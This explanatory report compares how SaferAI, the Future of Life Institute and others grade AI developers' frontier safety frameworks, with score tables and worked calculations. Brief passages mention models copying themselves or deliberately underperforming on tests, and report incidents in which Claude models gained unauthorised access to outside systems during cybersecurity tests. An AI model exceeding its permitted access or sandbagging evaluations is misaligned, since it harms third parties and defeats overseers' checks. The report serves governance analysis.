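# Ratings of AI developers' frontier safety frameworks and whether they create a race to the top

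## What are frontier safety frameworks, and who rates them?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or a developer losing control of an AI system. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one.

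Each company writes its own framework and decides how demanding to make it, so outside groups now grade the frameworks. The main graders are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology; SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management; and, until September 2025, AI Lab Watch, a one-person project.

### What a framework contains

Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety rules over decades, largely by learning from accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, SaferAI, 2025) argues that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be irreversible and a dangerous ability could appear before anyone has built a safeguard against it. A framework is therefore mostly a set of promises about models that do not exist yet.

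The company first chooses which risk domains to watch. METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared the published ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three most common domains were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI, by contrast, moved persuasion out of its framework and into other company policies. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These harms are real but mostly not catastrophic, and the framework has little in common with Anthropic's.

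Within each domain, the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested how much the model helped novices with biological work, how far it could automate the steps of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Poor tools or prompts can make a model look weaker than it is, so several companies also promise to draw out its full abilities. Most companies also say when they will test, typically before release and in some cases during training and after release.

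The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. These safeguards, or mitigations, are mainly of two kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Deployment measures, such as filters on users' requests and the model's answers, make misuse harder.

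A threshold and a mitigation together make an if-then rule. In the ideal version that Stelling and colleagues describe, the company picks one measurable indicator of risk and another of how well its controls work. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level. The company should state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and derive both levels from it.

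The rules that companies have written are looser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability. Its rule for biology and chemistry is roughly that if a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI calls this threshold "High". A higher threshold, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. How strict the "High" rule is depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "meaningful" and "sufficiently".

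A rule of this kind applied in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework, meeting the threshold required the company to put stronger safeguards in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

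Pause commitments apply when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy grouped the required mitigations into "AI Safety Levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in that first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. By METR's count, nine of the twelve published frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anthropic has since changed its terms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

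Finally, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's first policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews and approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could occur. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. According to the index, it is also unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from its executives, could stop a release.

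### How frameworks spread

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and no other developer published a comparable one for some weeks. When the UK government asked six leading companies for their safety policies ahead of its AI Safety Summit that autumn, only Anthropic had a framework to share. OpenAI published its own before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

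The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. At the summit, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included the largest American developers, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

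The text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more specific than voluntary pledges tend to be. Signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They can change their approach if they publicly explain why. The text includes no penalty for a company that fails to meet its commitments.

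Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, twelve had published frontier safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two fell short of what they promised. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

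That appears to be the most recent count to cover every signatory, so the position in late 2026 is only partly known. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, more than a year after the deadline. Its index leaves out the other four but includes DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two prominent Chinese developers that never signed and have not published frameworks.

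Legislators have begun to write frameworks into law. In the European Union, duties for providers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, finished that July. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models "with systemic risk", and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. GovAI also counts New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect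 on 1 January 2027, among the laws that build on company frameworks. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The Future of Life Institute notes that both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### The raters

Researchers began grading the frameworks almost as soon as they appeared. On 27 October 2023, days before its summit, the UK government released a list of 42 recommended safety practices, and six companies published their policies the same day. A team of 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, then compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind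 and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

Only one of the government's nine categories concerned frameworks, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI all lost most of their points there because they had not yet published a framework. Microsoft referred only to the policy that OpenAI was still preparing. The scores also depended on how well a company answered the government's request. Anthropic lost the most points under data controls, where it seems to have read a question about training data in general as being only about user data.

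One of that review's co-authors, Zach Stein-Perlman, launched AI Lab Watch the following spring. SaferAI and FLI followed within the year.

| First published | Rater | What it grades |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Leverhulme Centre | Six companies' safety policies, against 42 practices recommended by the UK government (a single review) |
| April 2024 | AI Lab Watch | What developers do about safety, judged from public information (ended September 2025) |
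| October 2024 | SaferAI | Companies' risk management; in 2025, twelve frameworks against 65 criteria |
| December 2024 | FLI | Companies' safety practices as a whole; in July 2026, nine companies on 37 indicators |

The ratings in the table measure two different things. SaferAI's 2025 study grades the frameworks alone, while FLI's index counts the framework as one of six domains and also covers matters such as whistleblower protection and harms that have already happened. A company can therefore do well with one rater and badly with another even if neither has made a mistake.

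All four are scorecards, which compare companies using grades or percentages. METR maintains a tracker, which records which companies made, kept or changed a commitment and need not contain any grades. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from 2026. METR adds that including a document in the index is not an endorsement. Anyone using the scorecards needs a record like this, because each grade applies to a particular version of a policy. SaferAI's 2025 scores, for example, don't apply to Anthropic's current policy, because Anthropic has rewritten it since then.

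The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which follows the sixteen original signatories and gives them letter grades. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge when Midas assessed them shortly after the February 2025 deadline. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework by then. Midas checked whether the document did what the company had promised in Seoul, which is a harder test to pass than whether a document exists, the information METR's list provides.

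Some raters have said that they want to change what companies do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped that their comparison would encourage a "race to the top", in which each developer raises its safety standards to avoid looking worse than its rivals. If ratings do set off such a race, developers with low scores should adopt evaluations or mitigations that they would otherwise have gone without, rather than just reword their frameworks. The frameworks of all leading developers should also share a minimum set of provisions.

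Either could happen without the other. Anthropic and OpenAI could pull further ahead while Mistral publishes nothing, or every company could adopt the same undemanding framework. Timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of ratings from that of governments. SaferAI and FLI published their first ratings within a few months of the Seoul deadline, and the European and Californian rules followed soon after, so a developer that tightened its framework in 2025 may have been responding to a government rather than a rating.

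## How do the raters turn published documents into grades?

SaferAI marks each framework against a long checklist and adds up the marks. Readers can retrace its scores almost line by line. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a panel of experts a file of evidence on each company and averages the grades they choose. FLI keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't retrace the average in the same way. AI Lab Watch scored developers on the actions that one researcher thought they should take.

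### SaferAI's checklist

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a model of AI risk management that SaferAI's Siméon Campos and others published in 2025. That model borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues call the result an aspirational benchmark and think low scores may be natural in a field this young. A score of 34% means that a company has written down roughly a third of what SaferAI would expect from a mature high-risk industry.

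The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and the thresholds it derives from that.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and checks that all of these keep working.
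- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process.

The researchers weight the criteria within a dimension unequally, based on their own view of what matters most. In risk identification, for example, covering the known risks counts for 40%, modelling how they could cause harm for another 40%, and looking for unknown risks for 20%.

Each criterion gets a mark of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A mark of 0% means the company does not mention the subject, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means SaferAI sees almost no room for improvement. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish no mention from a passing mention.

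The marks for how often a company promises to test its models range from 0% to 100%. Anthropic received 100% for tying its tests both to fixed intervals and to growth in the computing power used for training. Naver received 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, and Microsoft 75% for testing at least every six months. Google DeepMind, which promises only "regular" evaluations, received 10%, and OpenAI and Meta received 0%.

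A company that writes that it "may consider" a measure gets a lower mark than one that commits to taking it. Stelling and colleagues reason that a framework should settle a company's practices before a risk appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models at its High threshold, and Google DeepMind lists measures that its safeguards "may include". Both received 50% for defining their protections against misuse. OpenAI and G42 shared the highest mark for verification of those protections by outsiders, but it was only 25% because both companies decide for themselves whether to use outside verifiers.

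Under this rule, a company loses marks for admitting that it does not yet know which safeguard will work, and gains them for making a confident promise. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic. On some criteria, they give credit for outside audits even where a company has made no firm public promise, since an auditor can check what the company does.

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, covered every public document, including model cards and research papers. They also used a different scale from the later ratings. Companies received a grade out of 5, and only a grade above 4 counted as strong, according to SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Stelling and colleagues later limited the ratings to the frameworks, partly because a model card may record something a company did only once, and partly because large companies publish more and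 would have had an advantage. Model cards also vary in depth, even within one company.

The narrower scope means a company gets no credit for good work it has not promised to continue. In 2022 Anthropic described running open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to discover problems nobody has listed in advance. Its framework contains no promise to do this, so it scored 0% for looking for unknown risks.

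One researcher marked the first three dimensions, a second marked governance, and two more checked every mark for consistency between companies. The team repeated this until few disagreements remained, and re-marked companies that changed their frameworks during the process. Each of the 12 companies is marked on 65 criteria, which makes 780 marks. For each mark, SaferAI publishes its reasoning, the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words. A reader who thinks a mark is wrong can find the quotation it is based on and work out how a different mark would change the total.

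The grades measure whether a provision exists, not whether it is good. A company could score well by defining its capability thresholds clearly, but set them so high that a dangerous model would fall below them.

### One criterion from text to score

A company could meet SaferAI's ideal for risk tolerance by saying, for example, that it accepts less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

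OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. SaferAI checks this text in three ways:

- Has the company described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each domain? OpenAI received 50%.
- Has it attached a probability? OpenAI received 10%, because it gives the size of the harm but not how likely that harm would have to be before OpenAI found the risk unacceptable.
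- Has it expressed the whole tolerance in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability? OpenAI received 0%.

The average of the three is 20%, and it makes up 80% of the mark for risk tolerance. The remaining 20% depends on how the company arrived at its tolerance. SaferAI looks for consultation with the public or regulators, and for a justification if the company accepts more risk than other industries do. OpenAI scored zero on both, so its mark is:

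0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, which makes up 25% of the total, so risk tolerance can add at most 8.75 percentage points to a company's overall score. OpenAI scored 16% on risk tolerance, which added 1.4 points to its overall score.

Only Meta did better, with 22%. Meta names the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each domain, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, and received 75% on the first check without giving any figures. xAI gives figures for misuse (more than one hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but received only 50% on that check because it sets no tolerance for loss of control. Its final mark was 13%. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and ended with 4%.

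Some of these marks are debatable. On the second check, Meta received 10% for hoping that its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits, the same mark OpenAI received for stating the size of a catastrophe in deaths and dollars. The choice between 0% and 10% has little effect on the total, but it depends heavily on how generous the rater is.

### What the twelve companies scored

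Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of the rest, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. No company reached 50% in any dimension.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
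| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

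OpenAI led on risk identification, partly because it divides loss of control into separate problems, such as a model copying itself or deliberately doing badly on tests. Meta and xAI did best at modelling how a risk turns into harm. xAI describes in five steps how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues found no other published risk model of this kind in the frameworks. Few companies promise to look for dangers outside the usual list, and none scored above 10% for that. Cohere came last overall but had the best mark, 75%, for ranking risks by likelihood and severity.

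In risk analysis, most companies' thresholds rely on undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One of OpenAI's thresholds is more exact. It applies if AI can improve models by a full generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules.

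Scores for security ranged from 0% to 74%. Amazon scored highest, with nearly three pages of measures, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. No company scored above 40% for safeguards against misuse. Scores for protection against loss of control were lower still, with a median of 6%, and companies mostly describe research they hope to do. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, though such a promise would be easy to add.

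The companies' scores differed most on governance. Anthropic has a named officer responsible for its policy, protects employees who report violations, and consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board of directors. G42 was the only company with a full management-level risk committee. Google DeepMind scored 11%, in part because its latest framework refers to an "appropriate governance function" without naming the body that would decide.

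SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and discloses this in the paper. The framework may well be good, but a document written with SaferAI's help is likely to fit SaferAI's criteria.

Small differences in the table mean little. The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores, including 35% for Anthropic overall and 39% instead of 35% for OpenAI's governance. A single provision could also change the order at the top. Oversight by a body outside the board counts for 2.5% of the total, and Anthropic received 75% on it for its trust while OpenAI received nothing. If OpenAI had described a similar body and received the same mark, it would have gained almost two points and overtaken Anthropic. Such details are much less likely to account for the gap between these two companies and the median.

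### The peer ceiling

SaferAI also calculated the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i in the total, and mᵢ₁ to mᵢ₁₂ are the twelve companies' marks on it, then:

peer ceiling = Σᵢ wᵢ × max(mᵢ₁, mᵢ₂, …, mᵢ₁₂)

A company's ordinary score is calculated the same way, but with its own marks instead of the highest ones. In governance, the imaginary company gets OpenAI's mark for an advisory committee (90%), Anthropic's for a risk officer (75%) and G42's for a management risk committee (90%). Anthropic scored 10% for the advisory committee and zero for the management risk committee. Combining the highest marks gives a governance ceiling of 75%, while the best real company has 49%.

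The ceilings for the four dimensions are 47%, 28%, 54% and 75%. They average 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that low scores could reflect what companies have chosen to adopt rather than a limit on what they could promise. They also suggest that the dimensions have different problems. Banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run risk committees and audits, so AI developers could adopt the same practices. Methods for measuring the risk from a frontier model may not exist yet, which would explain why the ceiling for risk analysis is only 28%, close to the median of 17%.

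However, the figure for risk analysis appears to be too low. It equals OpenAI's own score, which would be correct only if no company had beaten OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension, and several did. For example, Meta scored higher on risk tolerance, and G42 received 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each threshold, while OpenAI received 10%. Applying the formula to the marks in the paper's appendix gives a ceiling of about 39% for risk analysis and about 54% overall.

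The correction barely changes the headline result, but it doubles the gap between the median and the ceiling in risk analysis, from 11 points to 22. Companies therefore have more to copy from one another than the published figure suggests. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling of any dimension, so the argument about missing methods holds.

Even if the ceiling is high, one company might not be able to carry out all these provisions together. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Those five may have something to learn from smaller developers, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with weaker models can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

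SaferAI also publishes its ratings on a website, which it last updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The percentages above come from the paper, which graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. When SaferAI released an earlier round of scores in July 2025, Campos told Semafor that writing plans down at all had been "a big step" for many companies, although many plans were still far from what experts consider adequate.

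### The FLI panel

FLI's Summer 2026 index spreads its 37 indicators unevenly over six domains:

- **Risk Assessment** (six indicators) concerns the tests that companies have actually run on their flagship models, including tests by outsiders.
- **Current Harms** (nine) combines safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, military use and the record of serious incidents.
- **Safety Frameworks** (four) uses SaferAI's four dimensions.
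- **Existential Safety** (four) asks whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and what research it does or supports towards that.
- **Governance and Accountability** (four) has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing.
- **Information Sharing** (ten) ranges from publishing a model's standing instructions to lobbying on safety laws.

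For each domain, FLI's staff prepare a grading sheet that explains every indicator and gives their findings on each company. They use companies' own documents where they can, and add benchmark results, journalism and other groups' research. The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation, so that reviewers do not judge Chinese companies by the American or European practice of publishing voluntary policies. This edition also includes a new summary of relevant US state laws. Reviewers can use the legal summaries as background, but the summaries do not determine grades.

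FLI fills some of the gaps with a 35-question survey, which it sent out on 20 April 2026. Nearly half the questions concern whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing, companies' internal use of models, and safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. Answering can help a company because it gives reviewers otherwise private information and because taking part is itself one of the Information Sharing indicators. Another indicator in that domain is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, though a company could share a great deal of information and still disagree with the statement.

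The seven reviewers include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades the domains closest to their expertise. Grades run from A+ to F and are based on absolute standards, so every company could in principle fail.

FLI sets no weights within a domain, so one reviewer may think a company's pause commitment matters more than everything else in its framework, while another may treat it as one detail among many. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping grades consistent. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall one. Since it does not publish individual grades, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a C or disagreed sharply.

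Because the six domains count equally, the framework determines only a sixth of the overall grade. If a reviewer gave the four governance indicators equal weight, whistleblowing would account for an eighth of that grade.

The panel's view of the frameworks is also not fully independent of SaferAI's. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for that domain, and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence. The reviewers choose their own grades, but if both organisations criticise the same weakness in a framework, they may be relying on the same reading of the text.

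### The nine companies' grades

No company received more than a C+ overall, and three failed: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
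| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, with clear definitions and tiers of risk. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its thresholds to security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. Meta's C- reflects strong work on how attacks might unfold but weak coverage of chemical and biological risks. xAI has some useful thresholds, but reviewers found no defined authority to act on them. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud avoided an F without publishing a framework, because reviewers gave a little credit for signing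 safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. SaferAI could not have given them that credit, because it marks only published documents.

The overall grades can differ from the grades for the frameworks because they also cover other domains. Meta's D- for Current Harms followed criticism of its record on child safety, including a $375 million jury finding. xAI failed the same domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to generate child sexual abuse material and fake nude images of real people. In Risk Assessment, even the leaders got no higher than a C+. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after staff had used the model widely inside the company.

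Existential Safety was the weakest domain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers, although reviewers found that even these three had "no explicit safety strategy". Some reviewers objected to the companies' main lines of research. One argued that studying a model's internal workings could at best detect a problem, but not prevent it. A company with a large programme in that field would therefore get less credit from this reviewer than from one who believed in the approach.

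Anthropic's overall score shows how the averaging works. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, a B is worth 3.0 points, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, and so on. Turning Anthropic's six letters into points, in the order of the table, gives:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. FLI averages the unrounded domain scores, and each letter shows only the band a score falls into. That is also why FLI can report that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment even though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same C+.

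FLI seems to round down. For all nine companies, the letters give a lower figure than the published score, by between 0.06 points for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. If FLI rounded to the nearest grade, some of the figures should be higher than the published scores. The overall letter grades fit the same pattern, since Anthropic has a C+ even though its score of 2.66 is much closer to a B-.

Several headline grades therefore depend on very small margins. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, xAI missed a D- by 0.05, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The full report gives OpenAI a C+ in one passage and a C in its results table. The numerical scores reflect the gaps between companies better than the letter grades do.

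### AI Lab Watch

For AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman listed actions he thought AI developers should take, grouped them into weighted categories, and gave each company a percentage based on what it had done. A written policy could count towards the score, and so could research or a safeguard that a company had put in place without promising it in a framework.

He rebuilt the scorecard in May 2025 and last updated it on 15 September that year. In the version that Stelling and colleagues cite, Google DeepMind has 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gives Google DeepMind 20%, but the match is a coincidence, because SaferAI uses a different scale and rates the company's framework rather than its conduct.

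Stein-Perlman himself had doubts about the numbers. Any such total depends on how its author weighs very different things against each other, such as protecting a model from theft and publishing safety research. AI Lab Watch had no panel to average out one person's judgment.

The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's record of technical safety research as evidence for the Existential Safety domain of its index, and has added newer work and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover. He also ran AISafetyClaims.org, which he last updated on 1 September 2025.

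### A rubric without grades

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed another method in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. They did not use it to grade any company.

Its criteria are much broader than SaferAI's. One is robustness, and Stelling and colleagues object that a criterion like this names a desirable quality without specifying which practices would achieve it. Two graders could agree that a framework should be robust and still give the same text different grades. SaferAI's narrower criteria make such disagreement less likely, but they also require the grader to accept a particular view of what good risk management contains. Stelling and colleagues expect that a framework that scores high on their 65 criteria would also do well on broader rubrics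 like this one.

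## Why do raters disagree, and what does a grade say about actual practice?

Raters disagree mostly because they count different things. For example, SaferAI put Meta just above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%. AI Lab Watch also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but gave Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, both overall and on frameworks alone.

| Rating | What it counts | Google DeepMind | Meta |
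|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Written commitments in the framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Policies, research and safeguards in use | 20% | 5% |
| FLI, frameworks domain | Mainly the framework, as a panel judges it | C | C- |
| FLI, overall | Six domains, including testing and past harms | C | D+ |

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's result to its detailed commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. Meta promises to map the causal pathways to each catastrophe it wants to prevent. It also gives example scenarios, such as an attack, automated from start to finish, that takes over a well-protected corporate network, and lists the abilities a model would need for each. Meta received 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve companies, while Google DeepMind received at most 29%. Risk modelling makes up a tenth of the total, so this difference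 alone gives Meta at least 1.2 points over Google DeepMind, slightly more than the published gap between the two companies. Google DeepMind also lost marks for discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The broader ratings also cover research and model cards. In FLI's index, Meta trails Google DeepMind in all six domains. Their letter grades are closest on frameworks and much further apart on Information Sharing, where Google DeepMind gets a B- and Meta a D+. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for finding out what Meta has committed to in writing, and FLI's overall grade for judging the company's general record.

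FLI's reviewers also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta on frameworks. Differences in scope can't explain this, because the reviewers work from SaferAI's own indicators and evidence. They may have judged newer documents. FLI collected evidence until June 2026, and it credits Google DeepMind with an update that extended its framework to misalignment and the company's internal use of its models. The reviewers may also have weighed the same provisions differently. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 27% for risk treatment and Meta 20%, so a reviewer who cared most about safeguards could accept all of SaferAI's scores and still prefer Google DeepMind.

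SaferAI and FLI both rank Anthropic's framework first and OpenAI's second, but they share evidence, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A rating that used different criteria and evidence would be a better check.

### Gaps between documents and practice

Stelling and colleagues say that their scores can differ from a company's actual practice. SaferAI underrates a company that does more than it writes down and overrates one that does less, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised to share. Ratings could make overrating more common, since they give companies a reason to make impressive promises for the sake of their reputation. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can't tell the two cases apart without independent audits.

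FLI has a similar problem, even though it looks at far more than frameworks. It can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

Anthropic scores highest with both raters, but its recent record includes failures that nobody could have found by reading its framework. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts,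 but missed a fourth from January. Staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, picks out another example. Anthropic disclosed that month that its classifiers, the automated filters that help to block misuse, had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. The gap was serious enough to worsen Anthropic's own rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. SaferAI's mark for misuse safeguards depends on how well a company describes its filters, so it would have been the same with or without the gap. FLI does count serious incidents, but it had stopped collecting evidence before Anthropic made either disclosure.

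### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and labeling AI-generated audio and images. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far the sixteen companies had fulfilled these commitments.

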